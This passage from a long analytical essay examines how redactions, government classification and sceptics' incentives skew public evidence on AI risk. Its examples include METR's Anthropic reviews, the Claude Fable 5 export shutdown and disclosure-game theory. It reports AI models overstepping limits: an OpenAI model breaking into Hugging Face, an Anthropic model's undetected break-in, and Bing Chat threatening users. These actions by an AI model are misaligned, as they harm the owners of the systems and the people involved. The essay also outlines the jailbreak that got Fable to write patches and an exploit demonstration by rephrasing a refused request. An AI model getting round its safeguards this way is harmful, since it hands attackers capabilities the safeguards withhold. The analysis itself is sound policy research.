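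The tally is stronger evidence against the idea that redactions make AI look more dangerous than it is. If only 20% of shifts were toward concern, the chance of seeing two out of two would be 4%, so the tally favours a bias toward complacency over a bias toward alarm by 16 to 1. These figures are only as reliable as the assumed percentages. Still, anyone who thinks that the information Anthropic withholds is mostly reassuring has to explain why METR has repeatedly failed to find reassuring material in it.

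In every review of an Anthropic risk report, METR agreed that the current risk of catastrophe was low or very low, and the hidden evidence has never changed that conclusion. It did change METR's view of how well Anthropic would notice trouble and how soon more dangerous models might arrive. Readers who only want to know whether a released Claude model is about to cause a catastrophe have apparently lost little to redaction so far.

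### Problems with the tally

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and invites an outsider to criticise them. There is no reason to think that its rivals hide the same things. A company with worse secrets would probably be less willing to give METR eleven weeks of access. If so, the tally understates how much the industry as a whole is hiding.

The "no change" results also tend to come from shallower reviews. In March, METR read a document and asked questions about it. By the autumn, it was spending weeks at Anthropic working with raw data. The hidden evidence may have become more worrying in the meantime, as one would expect if research was speeding up, or METR may have looked more closely. The dates fit both explanations. If the second is right, METR might also have found something in the earlier reviews if it had had more access.

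Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, but it does take free access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. SE Gyges, a critic of the arrangement, has also objected to the social ties between METR and Anthropic.

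These ties could bias the tally in either direction. Reviewers who want the company to invite them back, or who have friends there, may soften their criticism, which would hide some shifts toward concern. But people who choose to work at METR, like many people at Anthropic, tend to worry about AI already, so the two groups may agree too readily that ambiguous data is alarming.

There is some evidence that METR was not looking for confirmation of its fears. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR had wanted confirmation, it would presumably have started with a higher guess. The surprise is also evidence about the public record, which these people follow more closely than almost anyone and which had left them expecting too little.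 Mowshowitz blames the readers more than the record, arguing that insiders had already announced their conclusions. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times alongside Claude Opus 5.5.

Finally, Anthropic may not have minded the result. When METR published, the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and a finding that it improves its models twice as fast as before would frighten some readers and attract others. The shift on monitoring is better evidence here because a finding of weak monitoring would not attract anyone.

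### Who else gets to read it

Anthropic hasn't disputed METR's findings. Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid helping rivals.

This is a reasonable argument against publication. If the redacted bottleneck analysis shows which obstacles Anthropic has overcome and how, a rival could save months by reading it, and faster rivals would add to the risk that METR was trying to measure. This argument is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from people who don't build AI.

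On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete METR safety report. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he gave the company a week to hand over the full text or explain, for each redaction, why it had cut the evidence.

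Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline, December 4. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

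Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, narrowing his request to a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that he could see the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but that this did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it confidentially with a committee whose job is to scrutinise such risks. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

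Confidential access would meet most of Anthropic's stated objection, apart from the risk of a leak. It would also address a weakness in the evidence so far, because Anthropic wouldn't have chosen the committee. Its members would need technical help to understand training metrics, and they couldn't publish what they read. But they could say whether METR's conclusions seemed justified, and whether the hidden evidence left them more or less worried. In the US, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. He thinks legislators should ask for the full report and everything else the company knows.

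## Governments: classification and state testing

Legislators may find it as hard to learn what their own government knows as to get secrets from an AI company. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five US senators asked the administration to explain its limits on access to advanced models. The administration had forced two Anthropic models offline in June over what the senators called "an undisclosed national security concern". The senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

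Governments test whether AI models can help people build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or break into computer networks. They also spy on foreign AI programmes, investigate people who misuse models, and prepare defences they don't want attackers to know about. The public record understates the risk if officials hide a test in which a model succeeded at something dangerous, and overstates it if they hide a defence that works, an attack that failed, or how little evidence there was for an official warning.

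### Secret from the moment it exists

For most subjects, information becomes classified in the US only when an authorised official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. The 2009 executive order that set out these rules barred officials from classifying something just to prevent embarrassment. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Read literally, the rule covers even a private citizen who works out a bomb design alone. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government won an order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

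When an AI company asks its own model how to build a bomb, its staff probably don't know enough to tell whether the answer is right, and a right answer might itself be restricted. The company therefore needs a government agency's help to test its models properly.

Anthropic works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The agency's experts began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons from one about energy or medicine. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it,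 and they used it to build a filter.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts in a test and flagged none of the harmless ones. It doesn't report what the NNSA's experts found, so readers can't tell how good Claude's answers to dangerous prompts would have been without the filter.

Even the published score is hard to apply to real use. The filter labelled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three quarters of them were dangerous, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. On real traffic, the filter flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

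The filter's existence doesn't show that the experts found something bad, because the agency would probably have wanted one anyway as a precaution for later models. The agency also has reason to hide reassuring results, since explaining why Claude's bomb design wouldn't work would help someone correct it. The born-secret rule covers both good and bad news, so it probably misleads readers less than a company that hides only its failures. However, officials can still choose which summaries to release.

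### The classified cyber benchmark

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to covered models, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

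The threshold is classified too. The White House also kept its framework for working with companies private, although the order doesn't classify it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. Forlini's *Baffling* (2026) reported that only the companies invited to take part would know the details. The public doesn't know which models the scheme covers or which partners get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Officials then declined to produce the key ones, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director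 wouldn't name the participating companies.

The scheme could easily hide the most alarming hacking results, but it could also hide results showing that a much-feared model fell short of the threshold. The information that does get out tends to be alarming. In spring 2026, for example, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relayed press reports that NSA staff testing Anthropic's Mythos were impressed by how fast it searched for security flaws. Reports of unimpressed testers would be unlikely to make the news. On December 6, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported on a hidden effort by the agency and compared it to a secret regulatory regime. The effort was connected with an urgent warning about encryption that the US and large technology companies had issued together. If the NSA was worried enough to try to slow AI down, the public record was not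 alarming enough while that effort stayed secret.

The classified benchmark measures only hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that federal policy has shifted from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, toward security against attacks. The government may not have tested whether people could lose control of AI, so it may not have a secret answer to that question. A federal standards agency's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either, so classification has made an already private process more private.

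### The report on Claude Fable

Much more is known about the evidence behind the June shutdown. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a heavily safeguarded version of the model that it gave to selected security partners as Mythos 5. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards), and on June 11 Amazon called the administration about it. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

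The public therefore learned that the US government had forced a company to withdraw its best model, but not why. That day, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

Anthropic already had a copy of the Amazon report and had shown it to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She described its contents in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had taken some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several more steps by hand to turn the patches into scripts for testing them. Moussouris told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison (2026) reprinted, that this was "the model working as intended".

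Anthropic chose her and wanted the controls lifted, so it would have had no reason to publicise her opinion if she had found the report frightening. But Anthropic wasn't paying her, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She also described the method in enough detail for Amazon or the government to contradict her. The closest thing to a rebuttal, reported in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn 2026), was an unnamed source's claim that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly.

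About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They knew a lot about what other models could do, but Moussouris acknowledged that they hadn't read the report, so their signatures don't corroborate her account of what was in it.

More details came out on June 30, when the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which sounds worse than a script for testing patches. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests. Moussouris had said that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed, which was too pessimistic, and that trying would make the model worse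 for defenders, which seems to have been right.

Anthropic ran those comparisons itself. It also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published that assessment, which makes it weaker evidence.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a different account of the evidence. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that such assessments are CAISI's job, and that no interagency review had taken place or was required. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to the Executive Brief's *White House export controls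 shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. It was unclear what evidence the officials had.

How alarmed a reader should be by the shutdown order depends heavily on whether officials had evidence beyond the Amazon report, as Kessler testified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 10% chance that Fable's safeguards have a serious hole, and thinks the government is eight times as likely to shut the model down if they do. Hearing about the order raises her estimate to 47%. She then reads the Amazon report and decides that researchers would have got the same results with or without a serious hole. If officials had only that report, the order is no evidence of a hole, and she should return to 10%. If they also had separate evidence, the order is still some evidence of a hole, and her estimate should end up between 10% and 47%.

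Based on what is now public, the order probably made Fable look considerably more dangerous than it was. The controls lasted only 18 days, and the senators wrote that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". But Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and substantial computing power for testing, so officials may have lifted the controls partly because they got what they wanted. An administration official had told Axios that the government worried about any model at Mythos's level, a broader concern than one jailbreak.

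The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, asked whether any other AI developer had received one. The public found out about the order because millions of people lost access to a product. A company that received such a letter before releasing a model could comply without anyone noticing, and the public record would then understate the risk.

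### What state testers publish

Some government testers publish alarming results. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks. Its published results show that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the networks the institute was using in June, as Kahn noted. In early 2024, shortly after the UK government founded it, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information.

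A reader can learn most of what she needs from a result like that without seeing the steps of the attack. But she can't judge how closely the simulated network resembles a real one, and if it was unusually easy to break into, she will be too worried. Published results may also not cover the version of a model that matters most. The institute released details of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, but one of its staff, James Aung, pointed out that it hadn't tested GPT-5.5-Cyber in them, the version OpenAI was about to give to selected defenders.

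Findings from state testing have appeared weeks to months after a model's release. The British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their findings about four weeks after it. Results about safeguards can take longer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes looked for weaknesses in the filters on Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. It was published that September, nearly four months after the release. Waiting until a company has fixed a vulnerability is sensible, but readers then learn about the vulnerability and the fix together and never know how exposed the model was in the meantime.

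The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has less reason than a ministry to protect the government's policy or its relations with companies. In November 2026 its investigators showed that they could use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the chatbots' guardrails (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). How worrying this is depends on how much better the plans were than what the investigators could have put together with a search engine. Either way, the finding shows that a state body will sometimes publish bad news about American AI that neither the companies nor the White House would have chosen to announce.

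### The missile gap and the Iraq estimate

Governments began classifying AI results too recently for many of the files to have become public. Older secrets give some idea of which way classification can mislead people.

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American politicians and newspaper columnists warned that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the US. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy flights that showed little sign of a large Soviet force, but he couldn't cite them without revealing the flights. From August 1960, satellites photographed far more Soviet territory than the U-2s had, and by September 1961 a secret US estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, which was probably still too high.

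In February 1960 a classified estimate still projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, so someone with full clearance that winter would also have been worried. Secrecy misled the public most after the satellite pictures came in, when only the officials with access to them had good reason to stop worrying.

US officials edited the evidence on Iraq's weapons programmes before publishing it. In October 2002 intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate, and within days the CIA released a shorter public version. The public version dropped the words "we judge" from the claim that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, and so stated it as fact. It also left out that Air Force intelligence doubted whether Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions in 2004 and concluded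 that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

Restoring the caveats would have made readers less certain, but it wouldn't have led them to the truth, because the secret estimate's main conclusions were also wrong. This limits what the case can show about AI, since a reader who sees the secret evidence behind an official warning may find it weaker than she thought and still be misled by it.

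Both cases are famous because the alarm proved false and the files eventually came out, so they are a poor sample of what governments hide. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The military assured the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In 1969 a government weapons-safety engineer wrote in a secret memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from going off. The public didn't see the memo until 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it. Until then, the public record had made American nuclear weapons look safer than the government's own expert thought they were.

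American officials exaggerated the threat from Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons and played down the danger from their own bombs. If they treat AI the same way, they will make Chinese AI sound more dangerous than their intelligence suggests and play down the dangers that secret tests find in American models. The government has reason to play down the dangers of American models, since it calls them a national strength and the president has directed officials to make the most advanced ones widely available to national security staff. The Fable order was an exception, because officials seem to have overstated the danger of an American product. But the administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, so it had less reason than usual to protect this one.

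## Sceptics: incentives, unspoken views and evidence not sought

Governments and AI companies have files that somebody could leak or subpoena. Most people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe have no such files, because they read the same papers as everyone else. They can still bias the public record by not looking for evidence of danger, by keeping quiet about weaknesses in their own position, or by insisting on proof that only the companies could supply.

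Sceptics have little in common besides their conclusion. Some academics think nobody can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe, and they mainly risk their reputations. Nvidia, which sells the chips AI runs on, and companies such as Meta that release open models would lose business if governments restricted those models. Investors and political groups that oppose regulation may not doubt the danger, and may only think that regulation would cost them money or make things worse.

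The firms in this list do have private data, and a leak from Microsoft allows a rare comparison between a firm's private and public statements. In May 2026 its engineers met to discuss the security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos was finding in their software. ProPublica viewed a recording, and Techdirt reprinted its account. One engineer asked whether Mythos lived up to the hype, and a manager said yes. In April alone it had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Managers wanted to fix as many as they could by May 31, when they expected the rest of the world to catch up. A spokesperson later played down the deadline, saying that faster exploitation of new flaws "is not a new phenomenon", but conceded some urgency. Microsoft expressed somewhat more worry about AI hacking in private than in public.

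### Who has to produce the evidence

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, saying the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted new rules to wait until researchers understood how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

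Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence of danger before regulating AI makes that evidence harder to get. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose lawmakers will restrict a model only if somebody publishes proof that it is dangerous. Its developer thinks a thorough test has a 20% chance of providing that proof, and restrictions would cost $500 million. Testing and publishing then has an expected cost of $100 million. A reassuring result wouldn't benefit the company, because lawmakers weren't going to restrict the model anyway. If the law required a test before release, the company couldn't release the model without one. Companies have other reasons to test, such as avoiding a disaster, but a high standard of proof weakens their incentive.

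Lawyers give companies another reason to avoid learning about problems. Casper and colleagues quote a 2016 guide which warns that an engineer's email to his supervisor about a design flaw may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". If engineers follow that advice, there is no email to redact or leak. Sometimes a company knows what went wrong but doesn't explain it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

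Existing evidence may not meet a public standard of proof. A legislator who required published proof that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research could not use most of the evidence METR found informative.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it picks a case where the alarm turned out to be right, and someone could as easily pick the missile gap, where the alarm was false. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) makes the same comparison but acknowledges that some leaders of AI companies, unlike tobacco executives, draw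 attention to the risks of their own products.

The reply is that rules made without good evidence also do harm. The June order that took Claude Fable offline is probably an example. Restrictions that companies impose on themselves can backfire too. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

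Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while process rules govern how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list 15 aims, including registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. In February 2025, they counted only one that the US had fully achieved, a government AI institute.

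Casper and colleagues consider the cost of a registration rule that catches the wrong companies "practically negligible". They may be right about the cost, but a badly aimed rule can also fail to collect the evidence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below SB 53's compute threshold. A second objection is that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This response seems decisive against anyone who objects to disclosure but asks for evidence.

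Academics on the two sides are closer than the slogans suggest. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) says that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to generate it faster. Its co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who has called the idea of estimating the risk from human-level AI "not meaningful".

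### Money

According to Casper and colleagues, an earlier version of that article, from 2024, didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI firms. The authors later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the affiliations.

Industry money is so common in universities that it is a poor guide to anyone's opinions. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. The figure was 97% among those working on ethics, a field whose members often criticise the companies. The money probably has more influence on which questions researchers ask. Hiscott also cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any possible harm.

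Political donations are easier to trace. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political committees that launched in August 2025. Its aim is to support politicians friendly to AI (Fortune, 2025). Four people gave nearly all of the $75.5 million that its main committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife Anna. In April, the whole network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

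People who want stricter rules have spent heavily too. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on AI developers (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). By November 6, pro-industry committees had spent $27.9 million on the midterm elections, and committees critical of the industry had spent $44.4 million. Much of the total went to a single primary, in which the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, but that figure includes Anthropic's donations, so it overstates what opponents of regulation gave.

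Campaign money could affect what enters the public record later, though it doesn't remove findings already there. Leading the Future wants one federal law to override state laws. Some of those laws, including SB 53, make developers publish safety reports. If Congress replaced them with something weaker, developers could publish less. The network says it wants a national framework that protects users, so the effect would depend on what that law required.

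### The defence of open models

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies that release open models. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that such restrictions would cement OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead. In private messages and calls, they worked out a counter-argument that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence.

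On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that Microsoft, Meta and IBM had signed it, and it eventually had 77 signatories. The administration backed off, at least for now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

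Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. If so, the companies warning about open models had as much reason to exaggerate the danger as Nvidia had to minimise it.

The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas anyone can examine an open one. METR's difficulty in publishing what it saw at Anthropic supports their point about closed models. But open models add to the public record only if somebody tests them. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that White House officials told companies in August that the government planned to review only closed models for security risks. The government was soon considering adding open ones, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework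 to Open Models*, even though Huang had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before. If the exclusion had stood, the programme would have produced no results on open models to publish or classify.

### Respectable opinions

Researchers can have reason to sound sceptical even if nobody pays them to. AI funding has collapsed more than once, in periods known as AI winters, after the field promised too much. A participant in the 2019 LessWrong discussion of timelines wrote that many researchers feared another collapse, especially those who had lived through one. The participant said these researchers associated short timelines with hype and regarded long ones as "more scientifically respectable". Another participant described an even safer position, which was to say that human-level AI is far away but narrower systems will transform the economy. This position makes the field sound important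 without requiring anyone to think about catastrophe.

In late 2018 Geoffrey Hinton said that human-level AI was nowhere close. His later warnings don't show that he had been hiding his fears, since the models had improved enormously in the meantime.

Concern for respectability may also have affected people who worked on AI risk. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that human-level AI was about 30 years away. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses the organisation of promoting such views at the expense of more alarming ones. The estimate could have resulted from social pressure or from an honest error about how fast algorithms would improve.

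### Reassuring evidence that stays private

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics' case may belong to other people. Suppose ten teams each test whether a chatbot helps novices plan a biological attack better than a search engine does. Each trial has a 30% chance of finding an effect if the chatbot helps, and a 5% chance of finding one by luck if it doesn't. One team finds an effect and publishes, while the other nine find nothing and move on to other work. (If chatbots don't help, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would find an effect anyway.)

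The published result has a weight of ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8, in favour of the view that chatbots help, so it multiplies a reader's odds by six. Each of the nine unpublished null results has a weight of ln(0.70/0.95), or about −0.31. All ten results together have a weight of about −1, which would have cut her odds by more than half. Each null result is weak on its own, but leaving out all nine makes a reassuring body of evidence look alarming.

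There is no well-documented case of a team hiding a null result like this about AI and weapons. A team might reasonably hide one to avoid showing an attacker what to fix. The early experiments that lacked a search-engine group couldn't have produced a null result.

Businesses also have unpublished data on AI failing at ordinary work. A manager who has spent heavily on a disappointing tool has little reason to announce it, and the company that sold it has even less. Developers may also hide how their models perform on tests. Hiscott cites reports that Meta made its models look better than they were by submitting a specially tuned version, different from the one it released, to a public benchmark. If failures like these are common, the public record makes AI look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. The Microsoft recording is slight evidence against this, since the customer's private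 data confirmed the seller's claims. But bug-finding is unusually easy to check, and journalists might not have reported on a recording of unimpressed engineers.

People inside safety organisations may keep low estimates of the risk to themselves. Their jobs depend on the problem being serious, and they might fear that opponents of regulation would use a low estimate to argue against laws they support. There seems to be no published survey of whether safety researchers do this, so nobody knows how common it is. Such a survey would have to be anonymous, because anyone who admitted by name to hiding an opinion would partly reveal it.

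There is some evidence of pressure in this direction. In 2025, a forecaster who expected AI to take over all remote work in about 20 years counted as a relative pessimist about progress. The forecaster wrote that people in the field often treated estimates of one to ten years as the default, so anyone who disagreed had to argue against them. This example is about timelines, not risk, since someone can expect AI to arrive late and still be dangerous. The pressure also doesn't silence everyone, because this forecaster and several others have published their dissent.

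Sceptics rarely go back to report how their predictions turned out. One who took part in the 2019 discussion did so six years later, writing "I was way too bearish about the 'mundane' economic/practical impact of AI". The comment was about AI's usefulness, not catastrophe. The sceptic still thought some enthusiasts were too quick to equate human thought with what machines could do, but accepted that the people promoting AI in 2019, "whatever their incentives", had been right that others underrated it.

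## What readers can infer from silence

Readers who know that someone is withholding evidence can allow for that when they read the public record. If a company that publishes a lot has said nothing about a particular test, they can ask why and adjust their estimate of the risk. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, people can hide almost nothing from an audience that reasons this way.

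### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains what buyers should infer from a seller's silence, using the example of a man selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are in each box, his customers know that he knows, and he can't lie about it. If he says nothing, customers should assume the box is empty, because if it held three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should assume there are exactly six.

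The same reasoning applies to an AI company that has scored its model's safety from 1 (worst) to 5. Suppose each score is equally likely, everyone knows the company has the result, and it wants to look as safe as possible.

1. If companies never published their scores, readers would assume the average, 3. A company with a 4 or a 5 would look better by publishing, so it publishes.
2. Silence now means a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A company with a 3 therefore publishes too.
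3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so a company with a 2 publishes.
4. Only a company with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can work out its score from its silence.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman with many facts about his product. A buyer who can detect any withholding responds to it with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. By that logic, someone who reads a press release listing three of a model's ten safety scores should assume the other seven are no higher than the lowest listed.

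Readers could undo most of the bias themselves if AI companies were in the apple seller's position. But the seller can label a box of apples for free, while publishing an AI test result can give away trade secrets. Readers also don't always know that a result exists. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left the case where the buyer can't verify it for later work.

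### When the evidence may not exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, when disclosing it would move the share price without harming the business. One reason is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) analyzed this idea mathematically and found that companies disclose only part of what they know under this uncertainty.

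Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (safe), and there is a chance q that the company has no score. Jung and Kwon's condition then implies that a company will hide any score below

cutoff = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)

A company at the cutoff looks equally safe whether or not it publishes its score, because readers know a silent company may not have one.

| Chance that the company has no score | Scores it hides |
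|---|---|
| 0% | None, except the very worst |
| 1% | Below 9 |
| 5% | Below 18 |
| 20% | Below 31 |
| 50% | Below 41 |

If there is even a 1% chance that a test never took place, a developer can withhold the worst 9% of results without readers assuming the worst. With AI, readers' doubt is often much larger. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders didn't know whether the company had done any safety testing, and Anthropic itself didn't know about its model's January break-in for about seven months.

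Companies can also hide how much evidence they have. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a fund manager who started trading before opening the fund to the public. Investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can leave out a bad early stretch and present the shorter record as the whole one. An AI developer that ran ten versions of a safety test could similarly publish three and let readers assume it ran only those.

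Readers can also learn from a missing date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold accurate but ageing observations of something that keeps changing. Only those with fresh observations pay to prove how recent they are. If AI companies behave the same way, an undated test result is probably old and may describe a weaker model than the one the company now uses.

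Jung and Kwon also noticed that a company can later reveal that it had withheld a score. Suppose it scored 25 and kept quiet because readers took silence to mean 31. Then a leak makes readers assume 15, so the company publishes its 25 because that is now better than what they assume. Readers can then tell that it had the score all along, unless it ran the test in response to the leak.

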